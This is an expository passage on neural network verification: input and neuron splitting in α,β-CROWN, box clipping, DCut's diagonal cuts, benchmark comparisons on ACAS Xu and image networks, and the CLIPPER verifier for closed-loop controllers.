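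β-CROWN, a method for bounding networks after neuron splits, tunes these multipliers by gradient steps. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors and can split either inputs or neurons. According to Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

### Input splitting in α,β-CROWN

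For control problems, Li and colleagues recommend verifying in three stages. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once for the whole box. It splits the input only if those bounds are inconclusive.

The splitting follows the usual loop, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Another rule works like ReluVal's but uses the slopes of the linear bound instead of derivatives. Li and colleagues usually prefer the slope rule but say it does not always improve the bounds.

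The training method also affects verification time. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, they compare two ways to train a controller together with its Lyapunov function. One uses the verifier's bounds during training, and the other uses counterexamples. The network trained with bounds was five times faster to verify. The quadrotor has the same six state variables in both cases (two coordinates, a tilt angle and their rates of change), so the difference did not come from the number of inputs.

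### Clipping away the settled part of a box

When a verifier can't prove a property on a whole box, its linear bound may still prove it on part of the box. Suppose the output must be non-negative on the unit square and the verifier has computed the lower bound x + y − 0.5. The property holds wherever x + y is at least 0.5, so only the corner triangle below that line needs more work. Ordinary splitting doesn't use this information and divides the whole square.

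Zhou and colleagues use the discarded information in two ways:

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains the unsettled part. In the example, this is [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5], a quarter of the area. With five inputs and the same kind of bound, it would be 1/32 of the volume. The new limits come from a direct formula.
- Complete clipping also keeps the slanted line and uses it to tighten the bounds of neurons inside the network, with the same kind of multiplier as β-CROWN. For a single condition, the program finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the points where the expression's slope can change.

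Relaxed clipping doesn't shrink the box when the line cuts off too little. For example, if the unsettled part is x + y ≤ 1.5, the smallest box around it is still the whole square, but complete clipping can use the line even then.

Zhou and colleagues tested both on the three VNN-COMP benchmarks that they found hardest among those usually solved by input splitting. Besides ACAS Xu, these are lsnc, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys, which contains networks for computer systems. The baseline was α,β-CROWN without clipping. Boxes are in millions and times in seconds, added up over all the properties that the verifier proved:

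| Benchmark | Boxes, baseline | Boxes, relaxed | Boxes, complete | Time, baseline | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 | 66.4 | 5.3 | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 | 2.56 | 1.53 | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.44 | 2.30 | 2.14 | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

This relaxed version clips after each cut, so each half of a box shrinks separately. Clipping proved 139 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 138 for the baseline, and the same number as the baseline on the other two benchmarks.

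Running time did not fall in proportion to the number of boxes. On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of boxes by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining box took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of boxes and nearly doubled the time. The baseline times seem to come from the 2024 competition report, so hardware differences may explain some of the change in time, though the box counts are less sensitive to hardware.

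Clipping made a larger difference on harder control problems, where Zhou and colleagues allowed three days per problem. For a planar quadrotor, the baseline ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after processing 2.63 billion boxes, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after processing 1.11 billion. On a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

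Even with adaptive splitting and clipping, a problem with six state variables took nearly a day and used 1.11 billion boxes, about as many as a grid with 32 parts per side.

### Cuts along a neuron's boundary

Hjort and Rezine combine the two kinds of splitting. Their program, DCut, cuts the input box along the surface where an undecided neuron's input changes sign. For max(x, y), this surface is the diagonal y = x, and the two halves are enough for a proof.

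A diagonal cut leaves triangles, but symbolic bounds work on boxes, so DCut turns the coordinate axes until one is perpendicular to the cut. It then uses a linear program to find the limits of each half along the new axes. It computes the bounds in the turned frame and again in the original one, keeping the state of any neuron it has already decided. In the example, the turned frame still gives an upper bound of 3/2, because the box around each triangle is too large. But the neuron is now decided, so the second pass, in the original frame, gives exactly 1.

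Deeper in the network, a neuron's lower and upper expressions usually differ. DCut then makes up to three subproblems. In one, the lower expression is positive, so the neuron is active. In another, the upper expression is negative, so the neuron is inactive. In the third, zero lies between the two expressions, and the neuron may remain undecided. Because of this third case, the number of splits is no longer bounded as it is in neuron splitting, and Hjort and Rezine say that DCut may not terminate.

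On the ACAS Xu networks, with both tools run on the same machine, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of the cases. In one case, DCut settled 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal 621,592. In another, DCut settled 64 and ReluVal 33,000. Yet DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because its linear programs take longer than ReluVal's simple halving. Most of the problems were easy for it anyway, with 91% taking less than 10 seconds.

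The comparison does not isolate the effect of the slanted cuts, because DCut also uses Neurify's sloping lines. If the ReluVal baseline kept its original constant bounds at undecided neurons, some of the saving comes from those lines.

### Few inputs or many

ACAS Xu also allows input and neuron splitting to be compared on the same networks. In the results that Zhou and colleagues collected, nnenum, which enumerates the cases of undecided neurons, proved 139 ACAS Xu properties in 213 seconds. α,β-CROWN with input splitting proved 138 in 281 seconds, and with relaxed clipping added, it proved 139 in 150 seconds. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved 134 in 1,342 seconds.

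These tools also differ in their bounds, and the nnenum figures come from the 2021 competition, so small differences in time mean little. With five inputs, both kinds of splitting can work well, so Reluplex's much longer times in 2018 were not inherent to splitting neurons.

For images, Zhou and colleagues split neurons rather than inputs, because their CIFAR networks classify small colour photographs with 3,072 input values, far too many to split. On four image benchmarks, they measured how many properties the verifier proved with and without complete clipping. BICCOS extends α,β-CROWN by learning extra linear conditions from cases it has already ruled out.

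| Benchmark | β-CROWN | with clipping | BICCOS | with clipping | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

These four versions ran on the same hardware, so the comparison is cleaner than the one for ACAS Xu. Clipping settled between 1 and 10 more properties per benchmark. Even the best version left 37 of the 168 cifar100 properties unsettled, with a time limit of 100 seconds per property.

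Neuron splitting also handled much larger changes to handwritten digits than ReluVal had. On one MNIST network, BICCOS proved that the answer stays the same for 76% of test images when every pixel changes by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 brightness steps. The highest possible share was 76.5%, and the average proof took 7 seconds. ReluVal proved 72% of its test images for changes of only 2 steps.

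### Networks outside the benchmarks

Better verifiers account for only part of that difference in MNIST results. The network in the BICCOS test had been trained on adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes), while ReluVal's was apparently an ordinary classifier. In the quadrotor comparison, verification time also differed fivefold between two training methods. A high benchmark score therefore does not predict the result for a network with the same number of inputs and neurons but different training.

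N is difficult to predict because its formula includes the margin. An engineer with a new network knows d and w, and can compute an upper bound on L from the weights. But two networks with the same L can have very different margins, because the margin depends on the network's worst output, which is the quantity the verifier is used to bound.

The benchmarks also cover mostly small networks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the network least like a plain ReLU network was a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, an image network that contains smooth operations such as softmax. Clipping raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61% and halved the average time. These results do not show how the number of undecided neurons grows in a network with millions or billions of parameters.

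### Networks in a loop

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, each time taking the machine's state as input and outputting an action that moves the machine to a new state. An analyser that encloses the state in a new box at each step is therefore also subject to the wrapping effect, which splitting has to offset.

Suppose the controller and the machine together rotate the state (x, y) by 45 degrees and shrink it by 10% at every step. The state starts in the square with both coordinates in [−1, 1], and we want to prove that both are still in that range after 10 steps. By then, the true states lie within [−0.35, 0.35] in each coordinate. But the box that interval arithmetic computes to bound them gets 0.9·√2, or about 1.27, times as wide at each step, so after 10 steps it spans [−11.2, 11.2] in each coordinate.

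Cutting each side of the starting square into 17 parts (289 boxes) proves the limit after 10 steps. After 20 steps, proving the same limit takes 142 parts per side (20,164 boxes), even though the true set is smaller and the margin is larger. In a system with d state variables, a wrapping factor of g per step can multiply the number of boxes needed by g^d with each further step. For g = 1.1 and six variables, that is a factor of about 3 × 10¹² over 50 steps.

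Carrying linear expressions from step to step avoids the problem completely in this example because every step is linear. Real machines have nonlinear dynamics, and networks have neurons whose input bounds don't determine whether they are active, so each step reintroduces some error.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a verifier called CLIPPER for such systems. It lays out all the steps as one long computation and encloses the machine's nonlinear dynamics between linear bounds, so it can treat them like another layer of the network. By default, it encloses the state in a box at each step. If that fails, it carries linear expressions back to the starting state. It can split the starting box, a neuron in the controller, or the state at a later step.

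They tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying control systems, and compared it with five other tools. The systems have between 2 and 12 state variables. Four of the 12 specifications turned out to be false, so for those a tool only had to compute the set of reachable states. CLIPPER solved 10 problems, including proofs for six of the eight true specifications. The closest competitor, CORA, solved eight. Times for some of the problems, in seconds:

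| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no result |
| Airplane (specification false) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | no result |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result |

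CLIPPER's running time does not depend only on the number of state variables. It took 60 times as long on Navigation 1, with 4 variables, as on the airplane, with 12. In the unicycle and navigation problems, the vehicle's changing heading rotates the set of reachable states. CLIPPER reports that set as an axis-aligned box, while CORA uses zonotopes, which can tilt. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA's lead on these problems is likely due to wrapping, the overestimate that comes from enclosing a rotated set in such a box. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes longer.

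They also compared splitting only the starting box with allowing splits of the state at later steps too, using a budget of 96 pieces for each. On the unicycle, allowing later splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 and took 25% longer. On attitude control, it reduced the volume by a factor of 1.7 and took 15% longer. These volumes are in four and six dimensions, so the average side of the final box was only about 8% narrower in each case.
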